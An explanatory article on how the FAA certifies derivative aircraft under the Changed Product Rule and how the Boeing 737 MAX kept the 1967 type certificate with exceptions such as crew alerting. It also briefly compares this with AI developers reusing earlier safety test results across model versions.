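# Derivative aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX and incremental AI model releases

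## What does it mean to certify an aircraft as a version of an older one?

A derivative aircraft is a new model that its manufacturer certifies as a change to an earlier one. The regulator examines the parts that changed and any others the change affects, and relies on its earlier approval for the rest. The practice is decades old, but it became a public controversy after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had certified the MAX as a change to the 737, which the United States first approved in 1967. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem whenever they update a model they have already tested, because they must decide which old test results still apply.

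### Type certificates and the standards behind them

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues several approvals before an airline can carry passengers in a new aircraft. It issues a type certificate when it finds that a design complies with the safety standards that apply to it. A production certificate lets a manufacturer build copies of the design, and every finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is fit to fly. A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, as Elias (2021) noted in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress. A certificate from 1967 could therefore still serve as the starting point for an aircraft half a century later.

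Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations sets the standards for airliners. It covers airplanes that weigh more than 19,000 pounds at takeoff or have 20 seats or more. Part 25 consists of numbered sections. Under Section 25.1309, for example, a manufacturer produces a system safety assessment, an analysis of how a system can fail, how severe each failure would be and how likely it is. The FAA revises the sections as technology changes or as weaknesses in older designs come to light, and it numbers the amendments. Part 25 had reached amendment 137 when Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012. To know what standards an aircraft meets, one therefore has to know which version of each section it was certified under.

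After the crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation appointed an independent panel, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes how a certification project usually proceeds. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed design and applies for a certificate. The FAA then establishes the certification basis, which is the list of rules, each in a stated version, that the design must meet. For a wholly new design, these are, with some exceptions, the rules in force on the day of the application. The manufacturer then sets out a certification plan, listing the analyses, laboratory tests and flight tests it will use to demonstrate compliance. Inspectors check that the test articles match the drawings, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a final board confirms that the manufacturer has completed every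 item in the plan. According to the committee, the process usually takes five to eight years.

Rules written in advance cannot cover every design, so the FAA has some discretion. It can write a special condition, a rule for one aircraft, when a novel feature falls outside the existing standards. It can accept a design that does not meet a standard if other features compensate. It can also refuse to certify an aircraft that meets every applicable standard if the agency finds an unsafe feature. Compliance and safety are therefore separate findings in principle, although nearly all certification work goes into compliance.

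Throughout the process, the manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. The manufacturer's own employees make many of those findings under a system called delegation. The FAA authorizes qualified people or organizations to examine, test and inspect on its behalf, and while they do so they are legally distinct from the company that pays them. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 of these designees in the private sector, against roughly 1,340 staff in the FAA's own certification service. Boeing alone had 1,399 people in its authorized unit. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, including special conditions, exemptions and the approval of unproven technology. Supporters argue that the FAA could not otherwise match the industry's growth or expertise, and that delegation frees its engineers for the most critical questions. Critics see a conflict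 of interest, as Congressman Jack Brooks did in 1973 when he objected that "the regulated are regulating themselves." The Special Committee rejected the label "self-certification" but conceded that a company's commercial priorities can still conflict with the safety duties of its designees.

### What an amended type certificate adds

Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer an existing airplane with a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate. This was no great burden because, as the FAA recalled in the Federal Register (2000), the standards changed so slowly that a new application was subject to much the same rules as the old one. As technology began to change faster, so did the standards, and a manufacturer making an extensive change could face rules quite different from those its original product had met. The FAA's predecessor responded by requiring a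 new certificate only for the most extensive changes. For other changes, the manufacturer could apply to amend its existing certificate.

An amended type certificate approves a changed design as an addition to an existing certificate. The FAA's definition, *Amended Type Certificate*, states that the approval covers both the modification and its effect on the original design. The manufacturer must still show that the whole altered aircraft complies, not just the new parts, but it need not repeat any original proof that still holds.

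Boeing gave the MAX new cockpit displays, for example. It did not redesign the radio navigation systems or the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with other traffic, but the new displays affected both, so Boeing had to show compliance for them again. Engineers call a part that is affected by a change but not redesigned an "affected area". Boeing could rely on the previous model's approval for parts that were neither new nor affected.

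The result then depends on drawing the boundary correctly. If a manufacturer overlooks a connection between a new part and an old one, it will leave the old part out of the analysis, and the old evidence will be accepted by default. The regulator can catch the mistake only if it understands the change well enough to see the connection. The Special Committee acknowledged that the scope and depth of the FAA's review depend partly on how fully the manufacturer discloses its changes and how accurately it categorizes them.

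The size of a change also determines whether the manufacturer needs a new certificate, and whether the changed parts must meet current standards or may keep older ones. A derivative's certification basis can therefore span decades. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that the MAX's basis included rules as they stood in 1967, rules as they stood when Boeing applied, and versions from the years between.

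Long before the MAX, the FAA noted in the Federal Register that each model in a series may differ little from the one before it while the last differs considerably from the first. Because no single change looks large enough to require a new certificate, nobody has to examine the cumulative change. Some airplanes then in production had evolved from models first certified 25 years earlier. The FAA added that this did not make them unsafe, since in practice they had features that served the purpose of most current standards. But their manufacturers had not had to demonstrate compliance with all of those standards, and such features are weaker evidence than a demonstration that the aircraft meets the standard.

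### The 737 in four generations

The 737 is a short- to medium-range jet. The FAA issued its first certificate in December 1967 and has amended that certificate for each new model since.

| Generation | Models certified by January 2020 | First certified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100, -200, -200C | December 15, 1967 |
| Classic | 737-300, -400, -500 | November 14, 1984 |
| Next Generation (NG) | 737-600, -700, -700C, -800, -900, -900ER | November 7, 1997 |
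| MAX | MAX 8, MAX 9 | March 8, 2017 |

Each of the three later generations brought a new engine, longer range, lower fuel consumption and less noise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original aircraft. The Special Committee's figure of 13 amendments includes the MAX 9, which followed the MAX 8 in 2018. A long list of amendments is not unusual, and the Special Committee counted 43 for the certificate covering the Airbus A319, A320 and A321.

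Boeing's baseline for the MAX was the 737-800, an NG model certified in 1998, not the original 737 of 1967. Compared with the 737-800, the MAX was recognizably the same airplane with some substantial changes. Its engines were larger, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. Boeing also lengthened the nose landing gear by about 8 inches, reshaped the tail cone and modernized the flight deck. The new engine position made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in certain conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that played a critical part in both crashes. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

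### Why manufacturers and airlines like derivatives

The most obvious attraction is lower cost. The House Committee cited a 2011 estimate by the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia, made while Boeing was weighing its options, that a new airplane would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the existing one would cost about $3 billion. These figures cover all development, so they do not isolate what Boeing saved on certification. Even under identical certification rules, a manufacturer would have had good reason to keep a fuselage and wing it already knew how to build.

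Airlines have their own reasons to prefer a derivative. A company that already flies 737s has spare parts, mechanics who know the aircraft and, above all, qualified pilots. A pilot needs a type rating to fly a large jet, which is a qualification for that type of aircraft, and a new type requires a new training course. The FAA can require much less training for a variant of a type the pilot already knows. According to Elias, a board of FAA specialists tabulates the differences between the two aircraft, and airlines base a shorter course on that table. The FAA compared the MAX with the 737-800 in this way and decided that pilots rated on the older aircraft could qualify by learning the differences.

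By the late 1980s, international concern was growing that changed products had an unfair competitive advantage over new designs, which had to meet later standards. The FAA maintained that it tightened the rules in 2000 for safety, but acknowledged that complaints about competition had helped start the process.

Safety is also a serious argument for derivatives. An aircraft that has flown for years has a service record, which contains information that no test program can supply. The FAA wrote in 2000 that it made little sense to force changes on well-understood designs with acceptable service experience merely to satisfy a newer standard. Redesigning a part that works can introduce new faults. The Special Committee added that amendments let manufacturers introduce safety improvements that might otherwise have to wait for the next all-new airplane.

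This argument is a good one when the service record is relevant to what is being assessed. The FAA itself made exceptions where a new standard addressed a deficiency in the design in question, or where service experience had no bearing on what the standard required. A million uneventful flights provide strong evidence about an unchanged wing, but weaker evidence about how pilots will respond to a function that was not on board.

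Past experience also enters a new design less visibly, through engineering assumptions that the design team accepts as facts at the outset, often because they held for an earlier product. The Special Committee noted that regulations did not require manufacturers to tell the FAA their assumptions, although the important ones usually surfaced when the FAA reviewed how the manufacturer proposed to show compliance. An assumption can thus pass from one model to the next without anyone testing it again. The committee recommended that the FAA warn applicants about systems that manufacturers have adapted many times, where old assumptions may no longer be appropriate or may need fresh validation. The warning deserves some weight because the same committee defended the amended certificate and denied that new certificates make for safer products.

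### Versions and tests in AI

The AI side of the comparison concerns large models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data. The developer then carries out post-training, which is further training that shapes the model's behavior, such as how it follows instructions and which requests it refuses. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. If post-training continues after safety testers receive a checkpoint, the model the public uses will differ from the one they tested.

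A model version is a released model that succeeds an earlier one in the same product line. Developers choose their own version numbers, so the number is a poor guide to how much has changed. A release numbered only one decimal higher may be a newly trained model, or the old model with its behavior considerably altered by post-training. An aircraft manufacturer also proposes how to classify its change, but the FAA must then decide whether the proposal fits the rules.

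Developers commonly report a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. The most demanding treatment is a full assessment, which is the complete set of safety tests and risk analysis that a developer applies to a model it regards as new. Repeating this for every update would be slow and expensive, and might teach the developer nothing if the update is trivial. So developers are tempted to reuse earlier results, and often have good reason to.

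In both aviation and AI, someone approves a new product partly on evidence about its predecessor, which raises the question of when that evidence still applies. The FAA can legally refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas an AI developer often decides for itself whether to release a model.

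## How do the rules decide which parts of a changed aircraft must meet current standards?

Two sections of the US regulations determine which standards a changed aircraft must meet. Section 21.19 covers changes so extensive that the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Section 21.101, the Changed Product Rule, covers the rest. By default, it requires the change and every area it affects to meet the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applies. It also lists exceptions that allow grandfathering, in which a changed product keeps an older standard that a new design could not use.

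The FAA sorts changes into three classes:

| Class | Test | Standards that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | The change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of compliance | The latest standards for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |
| Significant | The aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold | The latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, unless an exception applies; existing standards elsewhere |
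| Not significant | The change meets none of these tests | Existing standards, if the FAA finds them adequate |

### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the present rule made current standards the default, a manufacturer changing an aircraft could choose between those standards and the ones listed in the aircraft's existing certificate. The FAA could require later standards when the old ones did not cover a novel feature, but it had no authority to require them simply to make the aircraft safer.

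The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), which proposed the new rule, describes a jet airliner that an unnamed manufacturer had developed through a series of amendments, none extensive enough to require a new certificate. The resulting airliner was about 40 percent longer than the original model, and its maximum takeoff weight was 92 percent greater.

The old version of Section 21.19 contained some fixed limits. For instance, a change in the number of engines automatically required a new certificate. But the FAA had granted many exemptions. In the 1980s it let three applicants convert the three-engine Boeing 727 to two engines without a new certificate, on condition that they met current standards in every area the conversion affected. The FAA proposed to drop the automatic limits and make that condition the general rule.

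The proposal drew more than 90 comments. Over half concerned small aircraft, whose owners and modifiers feared that the rule would make it too expensive to improve old airplanes. The FAA responded by keeping the old starting point for airplanes of 6,000 pounds or less and for the lightest helicopters without turbine engines. Under the FAA's final rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), manufacturers of all other aircraft had to show why they should not meet the latest standards, whereas previously the FAA had to show that the old ones were inadequate. After another round of comments on costs and paperwork, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2001) left the rule unchanged, and compliance became mandatory for airliners that December.

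The FAA wanted an essentially new aircraft, developed through a series of changes, to be about as safe as a comparable new design. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority doubted that the rule would achieve this. It objected that areas unaffected by a change could keep outdated standards indefinitely, and it wanted a limit. Another commenter suggested a review every ten years. The FAA replied that it saw no need for periodic reviews, because an area could keep its old standards under this exception only if the change was found not to affect it.

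This reply is consistent with a rule that only a change can trigger, but it does not answer the objection. An area that no later change affects can keep its original standard for as long as the model stays in production. The FAA can prevent this only by imposing a new standard on existing designs through a separate rule, which it sometimes does.

### When a change needs a new certificate

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, 2016) explains how to apply both sections. It is guidance, not law, but a manufacturer that uses its method must follow all of it. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil adopted the same tables of examples.

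According to the FAA, a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence does not apply to the changed aircraft. A manufacturer normally argues that a derivative is similar enough to its predecessor for the same models and methods of analysis to remain valid. If the change is too great for that argument to hold, the manufacturer needs a new certificate. Substantial changes to airliners include moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, changing the number or location of the engines, replacing an all-metal airframe with an all-composite one, and flying faster than sound.

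A change must be very extensive to require a new certificate. Even then, the manufacturer may reuse old data that are still valid for the new aircraft, but it can no longer keep the old design's standards.

### What makes a change significant

Most of the argument over a derivative is about whether the change is significant. A change is automatically significant if it meets any of three tests.

- **General configuration.** The change makes the aircraft distinct from other models, for example in its performance or in whether major components are interchangeable. Adding a cargo door to turn a passenger airplane into a freighter meets this test.
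- **Principles of construction.** The manufacturer changes the materials or methods of construction enough to require extensive reinvestigation, as when it replaces metal with composites in the primary structure.
- **Assumptions used for certification.** The change invalidates the evaluations and decisions that led to the original approval. These include the methods of showing compliance, the limits within which the aircraft may fly and, where necessary, pilot training. Voice-operated cockpit controls would probably invalidate such assumptions, whereas a touchscreen typically would not.

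The FAA applies these tests to the whole aircraft, not to the part that changed. *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an FAA order to its staff, explains that a change at this level makes the product distinct from other models in, for example, range, payload, speed or design principles. A change to a single system does not usually qualify, but it can if it alters how the aircraft operates or performs, as a switch to electronic flight controls might.

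The FAA considers an engine change significant if it increases thrust by more than 10 percent. A wider nacelle, the housing around the engine, is also a significant change if the extra width affects the performance and flying qualities of the whole airplane. Moving an engine to accommodate a different size, as Boeing did on the MAX, can also make the change significant. A different engine in the same position is not a significant change if it adds less than 10 percent to the thrust and works on the same principle.

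A new model usually contains many changes, so the manufacturer first sorts them into groups. Changes belong together if one depends on another. For example, to fit more passengers, a manufacturer may insert an extra section of fuselage. The longer airplane is heavier and needs more thrust, so the FAA would assess these changes as one group. If the manufacturer modernizes the cockpit at the same time, that is probably a separate change, because the extra passengers do not require it. One new model can therefore combine a significant change that must meet the latest standards with an unrelated one that keeps the old standards.

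The FAA explicitly bars classifying a change as significant because a later amendment to a safety standard is important. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's suggestion in 2000 that an amended standard could itself be a sign that the old certification assumptions no longer held. Under the 2016 guidance, a system that changes only modestly may stay under an old standard even if the FAA has since found that standard inadequate, unless the FAA intervenes on other grounds.

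The FAA can require later standards even when a change is not significant, because it must find that the standards applied to any change are adequate. Suppose a manufacturer adds an electronic display of critical flight data to an older airplane whose standards do not cover lightning or strong radio fields. The change is not significant, but the FAA will still require the manufacturer to meet the later standards on both. If no suitable standard exists, the FAA can write a special condition.

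Normally an FAA project manager makes a preliminary finding on the manufacturer's proposed classification, and a more senior office makes the final one. The exception is for certain delegated projects that the manufacturer's authorized unit does not have to notify the FAA about in advance. The FAA treats these as not significant from the outset, provided the unit follows its approved procedures. This saves the FAA many routine decisions, but the unit must recognize when a project is not routine.

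### How a series of small changes adds up

When classifying a change, the manufacturer must include earlier changes whose effects accumulate. In an example from the FAA, an airplane's weight has already risen by 4 percent and then by another 3 percent, without any update to the standards it must meet. If the manufacturer now proposes a further 5 percent, the change counts as an increase of about 12 percent. The FAA regards an increase of more than 10 percent in an airliner's design weight as significant, so this change is significant even though each of the three increases is below 10 percent.

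The count goes back only to the last time the manufacturer updated the relevant standards for that area. This is reasonable because an update requires the manufacturer to examine the area afresh, but it means that different areas of the same aircraft can have different counts. In another of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer wants to modify the X-300, which derives from the X-200, which derives from the X-100. Most of the standards have been updated over the years, but the one for damage tolerance, a structure's ability to withstand cracks and other damage, is still the version that applied to the X-100. The manufacturer must therefore review both earlier changes and consider whether that standard now needs updating.

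In principle, manufacturers cannot split up a project to keep its changes from being assessed together. A company that plans to reach its final design in stages must tell the FAA about that plan when it first applies, and the FAA can reassess the stages as a group.

The method works best for quantities that can be added, such as weight, thrust and length. It is less clear how to add up different kinds of changes, such as a new display, a reshaped tail and a software function. The manufacturer still has to consider their combined effect on the aircraft, but it cannot use a percentage to determine when the total has become significant.

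### How manufacturers identify affected areas

Once a change is significant, the next step is to determine which areas of the aircraft it affects. The FAA distinguishes physical changes from functional ones. Adding winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag, physically changes the ends of the wing and increases the load on the structure further in. That structure may already be strong enough to need no alteration, but carrying more load is a functional change. It is therefore an affected area, and the manufacturer must show again that it complies.

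Adding a fuel tank can change how fuel moves between the existing tanks and how the gauges measure it, so the whole fuel system may become an affected area even though the original tanks are unchanged. Characteristics of the whole aircraft, such as handling and evacuation, also count as areas.

The FAA lists questions to help manufacturers find these connections. Does the change have a functional effect on an unchanged part of the same system? Must an unchanged part help meet a requirement that applies to the whole system? Does the change invalidate the existing proof of compliance? If the answer to any of these is yes, the area is considered affected. The questions are sensible, but an engineer who doesn't realize that a new function changes the demands on an old sensor will answer no in good faith.

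A single component can fall partly under current standards and partly under older ones. If a manufacturer changes the fitting that attaches a passenger seat to the floor, the change affects the seat's structure, which must then meet current structural standards. The fabric is unaffected, so it can stay under the older fire standard without a new test.

The FAA narrowed the wording of this part of the rule in December 2012. The 2000 version required the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" complied, which taken literally meant the entire aircraft. The new text refers to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), which responds to comments on the amendment, that manufacturers had never in practice shown compliance for the entire aircraft, so the amendment only made the text match what they did.

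Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, raised a broader concern that if the rule no longer referred to the whole product, manufacturers might assess each change separately and overlook the combined effect. The FAA replied that this confused what a manufacturer must prove, which the amendment limited, with how the FAA judges whether a change is significant. It would still judge significance by the effect on the whole aircraft, in the context of earlier changes. That is a sound reading of the rule, but the amendment makes it even more important to identify the affected areas correctly, because manufacturers no longer have a nominal duty to show that everything else complies.

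### When a significant change can keep older standards

Even in an area affected by a significant change, the manufacturer can ask to use an older standard on either of two grounds. It must justify the request separately for each regulation, and the standard cannot be older than the one that applied to the model it is changing.

The first ground is that the latest standard would not contribute materially to safety. The FAA's example is the fuel valve of an auxiliary power unit, the small engine that supplies an aircraft with electricity and air on the ground. The latest standard requires an indicator that shows the crew the valve's position, to prevent fuel from accumulating and catching fire after repeated failed starts. The manufacturer's design has no indicator, but it monitors the valve, stops the start if the valve is in the wrong position, warns the crew and blocks further attempts.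 Together with a long and satisfactory service record, this can justify keeping the older standard.

In the comments on the 2000 rule, one critic worried that an older version of a product would "bask in the glow" of a newer version's good service record, when the newer version had that record because it met a standard the older one did not. The FAA replied that it would consider only the service experience of the version in question.

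Under this heading, the FAA also excuses what it calls secondary changes. These are alterations that another change makes necessary, that only restore what the aircraft could already do, and that nobody would have made for their own sake. An alteration does not qualify if it creates a new limitation or requires a change to the flight manual.

The other ground is that compliance would be impractical, which here means that its cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. The manufacturer considers how often the hazard occurs, how severe it is, how well the new standard would prevent it and what compliance would cost. It cannot cite its own lack of money or the expense of revising documents. The FAA concedes that clear criteria for this judgment are difficult to specify, and its worked examples are the best guide to how it decides.

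### A longer fuselage, from classification to standards

In one of those examples, a manufacturer lengthens an airliner by 20 feet to carry more passengers. The change is not substantial, but the FAA lists a fuselage stretch as significant because it alters the general configuration and invalidates certification assumptions. The latest standards therefore apply to the new fuselage and everything the stretch affects. The cabin interior must meet them even if the manufacturer keeps the same seats and panels, because a longer cabin changes how passengers evacuate and the forces on them in an emergency landing.

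The airplane is now heavier, so the manufacturer replaces its two-wheel landing gear with four-wheel gear. This changes the pattern of debris that the wheels throw at the wing, which contains fuel tanks with access covers. The manufacturer does not want to redesign the covers. Their existing standards predate Amendment 25-69, the amendment to Part 25 that requires these covers to resist fire and likely impacts. The covers are an affected area because the debris pattern has changed, even though their design has not.

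The manufacturer argues that new covers would be impractical. Large jets had made 200 million departures with two relevant accidents, one of which killed many people. The manufacturer expects to build more than 2,000 airplanes, each making five flights a day. At the historical rate, a fleet of 2,000 would have one such accident about every 27 years. New covers would prevent most such accidents at little cost, so the FAA rejects the exception and requires the later standard. The FAA would also have had reason to require it because it regards vulnerable covers as an unsafe feature.

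The stretch also requires changes to the fuel tank wiring. The latest standard adds mandatory maintenance limits to preserve the features that prevent a spark from igniting the fuel. The record shows 18 tank explosions in the same number of departures, and the limits would cost little to introduce. The FAA again requires the latest standard.

Finally, the manufacturer lists each regulation with its old version, the version in force on the date of application and the version it proposes to use. The same regulation can appear twice. In a sample list from the FAA, the Amendment 25-123 version of Section 25.1309, which requires a system safety assessment, applies to the changed and affected areas, and the Amendment 25-41 version applies to the rest of the aircraft.

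In a companion example with the opposite outcome, a company converts a passenger airplane into a freighter, which is also a significant change. The latest standard would require the floor to survive a sudden loss of pressure through a hole of 5.74 square feet. The original floor could withstand a hole of 1.1 square feet. The company's reinforcements raise that to 3.65 square feet at the front and 2.65 at the back, and strengthening the floor further would require major modifications to its beams. The FAA describes the reinforced floor as nearly in full compliance and accepts the older standard.

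"Nearly" overstates the compliance of a floor that meets 64 percent of the requirement at one end and 46 percent at the other. There had been four relevant accidents in 200 million departures. For a fleet of 2,000 airplanes each making two flights a day, that is about one every 34 years, so the hazard was not much rarer than the one for the fuel tank covers. The main differences were that the floor would have been expensive to fix and that the company had already improved it considerably.

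## Why did Boeing keep the 737 certificate, and which current standards did the MAX not have to meet?

Boeing kept the 737 certificate because it decided in 2011 to put new engines on an existing airplane, and the rules did not require a new certificate for that change. It then promised airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, so it had a strong reason to change the cockpit as little as possible. The FAA applied newer standards to many parts of the MAX but allowed exceptions to about 40 regulations. The most disputed exception was to the standards for alerts that warn pilots of problems.

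### The decision to re-engine the 737

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. At first Boeing did not plan to do the same with the 737. It had been considering a replacement for the 737 since 2005, and in January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of its airliner division, told employees that Boeing should probably build a new small airplane toward the end of the decade. He said it was hard to make a business case for new engines on the 737.

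American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed that. According to press accounts cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, American's chief executive called Boeing's in the spring of 2011 to warn that American was about to order hundreds of airplanes from Airbus. On July 20, Airbus announced American's order for 260 aircraft, including 130 A320neos. American also committed to 100 existing 737-800s and 100 re-engined 737s, although Boeing had not yet given the re-engined model final approval. Boeing launched that model as the 737 MAX on August 30, with commitments from five airlines for 496 airplanes. By the time the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders.

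Boeing probably saved far more by not designing a new airplane than by avoiding a new certificate. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022) describes an FAA-commissioned study in which MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, calculated that a completely new certification would add about $750 million to the cost of a derivative. Aboulafia's estimates for a new airplane and a re-engined 737 differed by about $7 billion, though all these figures are rough.

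Once Boeing chose to re-engine the 737, there was little question that it would keep the existing certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. But it criticized the guidance they applied, because the guidance's examples of substantial changes focus on large structural alterations and leave out changes to software or the crew's role.

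### How a training goal constrained the design

The FAA sets the level of training pilots need to move to a new variant. Level B consists of computer-based lessons, while a higher level could require flight simulator sessions. Boeing wanted NG pilots to need no more than Level B.

In December 2011, before applying for certification of the MAX, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the plane's first US customer. Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It would also cover the cost of training beyond 10 hours if the FAA required more than that or required a simulator. The House Committee put the potential penalty at nearly $400 million. That total appears to include 115 airplanes that Southwest had an option to buy but had not ordered. Without them, it would be about $280 million.

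The penalty was small compared with Boeing's earnings on each MAX, which the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated at $12 million to $15 million. A shortage of simulators was a larger commercial problem. In January 2020 there were still only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. If the FAA had required simulator sessions, airlines might have waited months or years to train everyone.

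The goal therefore influenced the aircraft's design. A Boeing presentation in September 2013 listed training no greater than Level B among the program's ground rules. In March 2014, an employee warned that adding two new alerts could jeopardize Level B training, which Boeing had already promised its customers. The House Committee also concluded that cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training contributed to Boeing's decision to leave out synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that can be used to check the sensors.

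The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle decides what training pilots need for a new variant by comparing it with the old one in flight tests. The group said it could not give even a preliminary answer on the MAX until it finished those tests, which it did in late 2016. Boeing nevertheless announced in July 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

In May 2015 the group objected in an internal memo. It listed six new systems that might require more training, not including MCAS, and considered three of them likely to need a simulator. The group also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification standards because of their effect on pilot training. A training target was thus affecting which safety standards Boeing was willing to accept.

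After its flight tests, the group was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its concerns, and it provisionally approved Level B on August 17, 2016. This decision mainly affected US airlines, so Boeing also discouraged foreign airlines from setting stricter requirements. In June 2017 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, told one airline that it would gain nothing from a three-hour simulator session. That month he also complained to a colleague that Lion Air, which would later suffer the first crash, might want simulator training.

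Boeing's managers defended the goal on safety grounds. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee's investigators that a pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and would not have to keep remembering which airplane it was if the two looked and handled alike. This is a good reason to make the airplanes similar, but it does not show that pilots can skip practice on the parts that differ. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that pilots need to be trained on new automation, including how it fails and how to recover.

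### The standards in the MAX's certification basis

Boeing applied on June 30, 2012, listing 201 changes from the 737-800: 94 to systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload equipment. Three weeks later, the FAA found that together these changes made the MAX a significant change at the level of the whole airplane, so the latest standards applied by default. In December 2019, the FAA's website still described the differences between the MAX and the NG as minor, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

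The certification basis that Boeing and the FAA negotiated for the MAX combined several sets of requirements. According to a 2016 FAA notice in the Federal Register, the rules already listed in the 737's certificate were Part 25 as it took effect in February 1965, with Amendments 25-1 to 25-77 and some exceptions. Boeing had to meet either these rules or those in force when it applied, except where the FAA agreed to an earlier amendment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that Boeing also chose to comply with some amendments that took effect after it applied. The FAA also imposed "additional design requirements and conditions", a category that its guidance does not define.

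Parts of the MAX's design were as old as the oldest rules it was certified under. It still had a federated architecture, in which functions such as the autopilot and the autothrottle each have their own computer system and these systems are only loosely connected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this architecture to the original 737 and found that newer design concepts had been applied to the MAX unevenly, because Boeing and the FAA had judged some of them impractical.

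The count of about 40 regulations with exceptions is a poor measure of risk. An exception may cover only a small part of the airplane, and one listed regulation, Section 25.607, deals with fasteners. The list is also incomplete. Section 25.1302 requires that cockpit equipment, individually and in combination, let trained pilots perform their tasks safely. The certificate lists no exception to it, which implies that the whole aircraft complied, but the FAA had applied it only in part. A reader would have needed considerable background knowledge to discover this from the certificate.

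### The crew-alerting exception

Section 25.1322 sets the standard for cockpit alerts. The original Part 25 had no such section, and the NG met the version from Amendment 25-38. By the time Boeing applied to certify the MAX, Amendment 25-131 had set the current version. Many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, so by default they had to meet it.

The FAA excused Boeing from four clauses of the current rule on crew alerts, according to a Seattle Times review of Boeing's submission, *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*. One clause requires an alert to attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Another requires the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. A third requires a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with the crew's work. Judging by the paragraphs that the Joint Authorities Technical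 Review lists as applying to the MAX, the fourth requires a separate category for advisories, the least urgent alerts. The rest of the rule applied to the MAX.

The standard does not prescribe a particular product, but Boeing concluded in a presentation on June 14, 2012, that a compliant design would resemble the 787's and include an Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS). EICAS displays faults on a screen and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. It or an equivalent had been common in newly certified airliners since 1982, and every other Boeing airliner in production had it. The presenters warned that full compliance would bring considerable cost, delay and extra pilot training. They proposed seeking an exception on the ground that compliance was impractical, and asked for help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and for support from Boeing's FAA-authorized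 employees.

In its submission to the FAA, Boeing began with the 737's service record. By 2011 the 737 family had flown 321 million hours and made 213 million departures. Boeing identified three fatal accidents between 2002 and 2011 in which a weakness in the alerts had played a part, and described how it had dealt with each:

- **Helios Airways, 2005.** The crew mistook a horn warning of lost cabin pressure for a different alert with the same sound, and 121 people died. Boeing added a light to distinguish the two.
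- **Aeroflot-Nord, 2008.** The captain responded to a bank-angle warning by turning the wrong way, and 88 people died. Boeing designed a voice alert and an arrow to show the correct direction.
- **Turkish Airlines, 2009.** The crew noticed a visual warning of low airspeed too late, and nine people died. Boeing added a voice warning.

Boeing saw no reason to expect a significantly different accident rate for the MAX than for the NG. It also argued that a new alerting system could cause confusion, because pilots would move between two sets of alerts for many years. About 6,400 737s were in service, and the MAX would not make up most of the fleet until around 2030.

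Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars. The estimate covered redesign, new documents and training across a system that 75,000 pilots used, so airlines would have paid part of it. Aboulafia estimated that an entire new airplane would cost about as much.

In February 2014 the FAA noted that it and Boeing might differ over the reasons for some of the proposed exceptions. The FAA recorded that a major reason for avoiding the latest amendment was to keep the cockpit common to the 737 fleet, and that Boeing expected an EICAS-type system to have a major effect on training. In April it accepted that the safety benefit of full compliance did not justify the cost. Boeing had asked for an exception under the Changed Product Rule, which did not require the FAA to publish a notice or invite comments, as an exemption would have.

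The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for setting the certification basis. An FAA safety engineer who spoke anonymously to The Seattle Times called the 737's displays old technology, but saw some merit in the argument against requiring a huge change for a small gain in safety.

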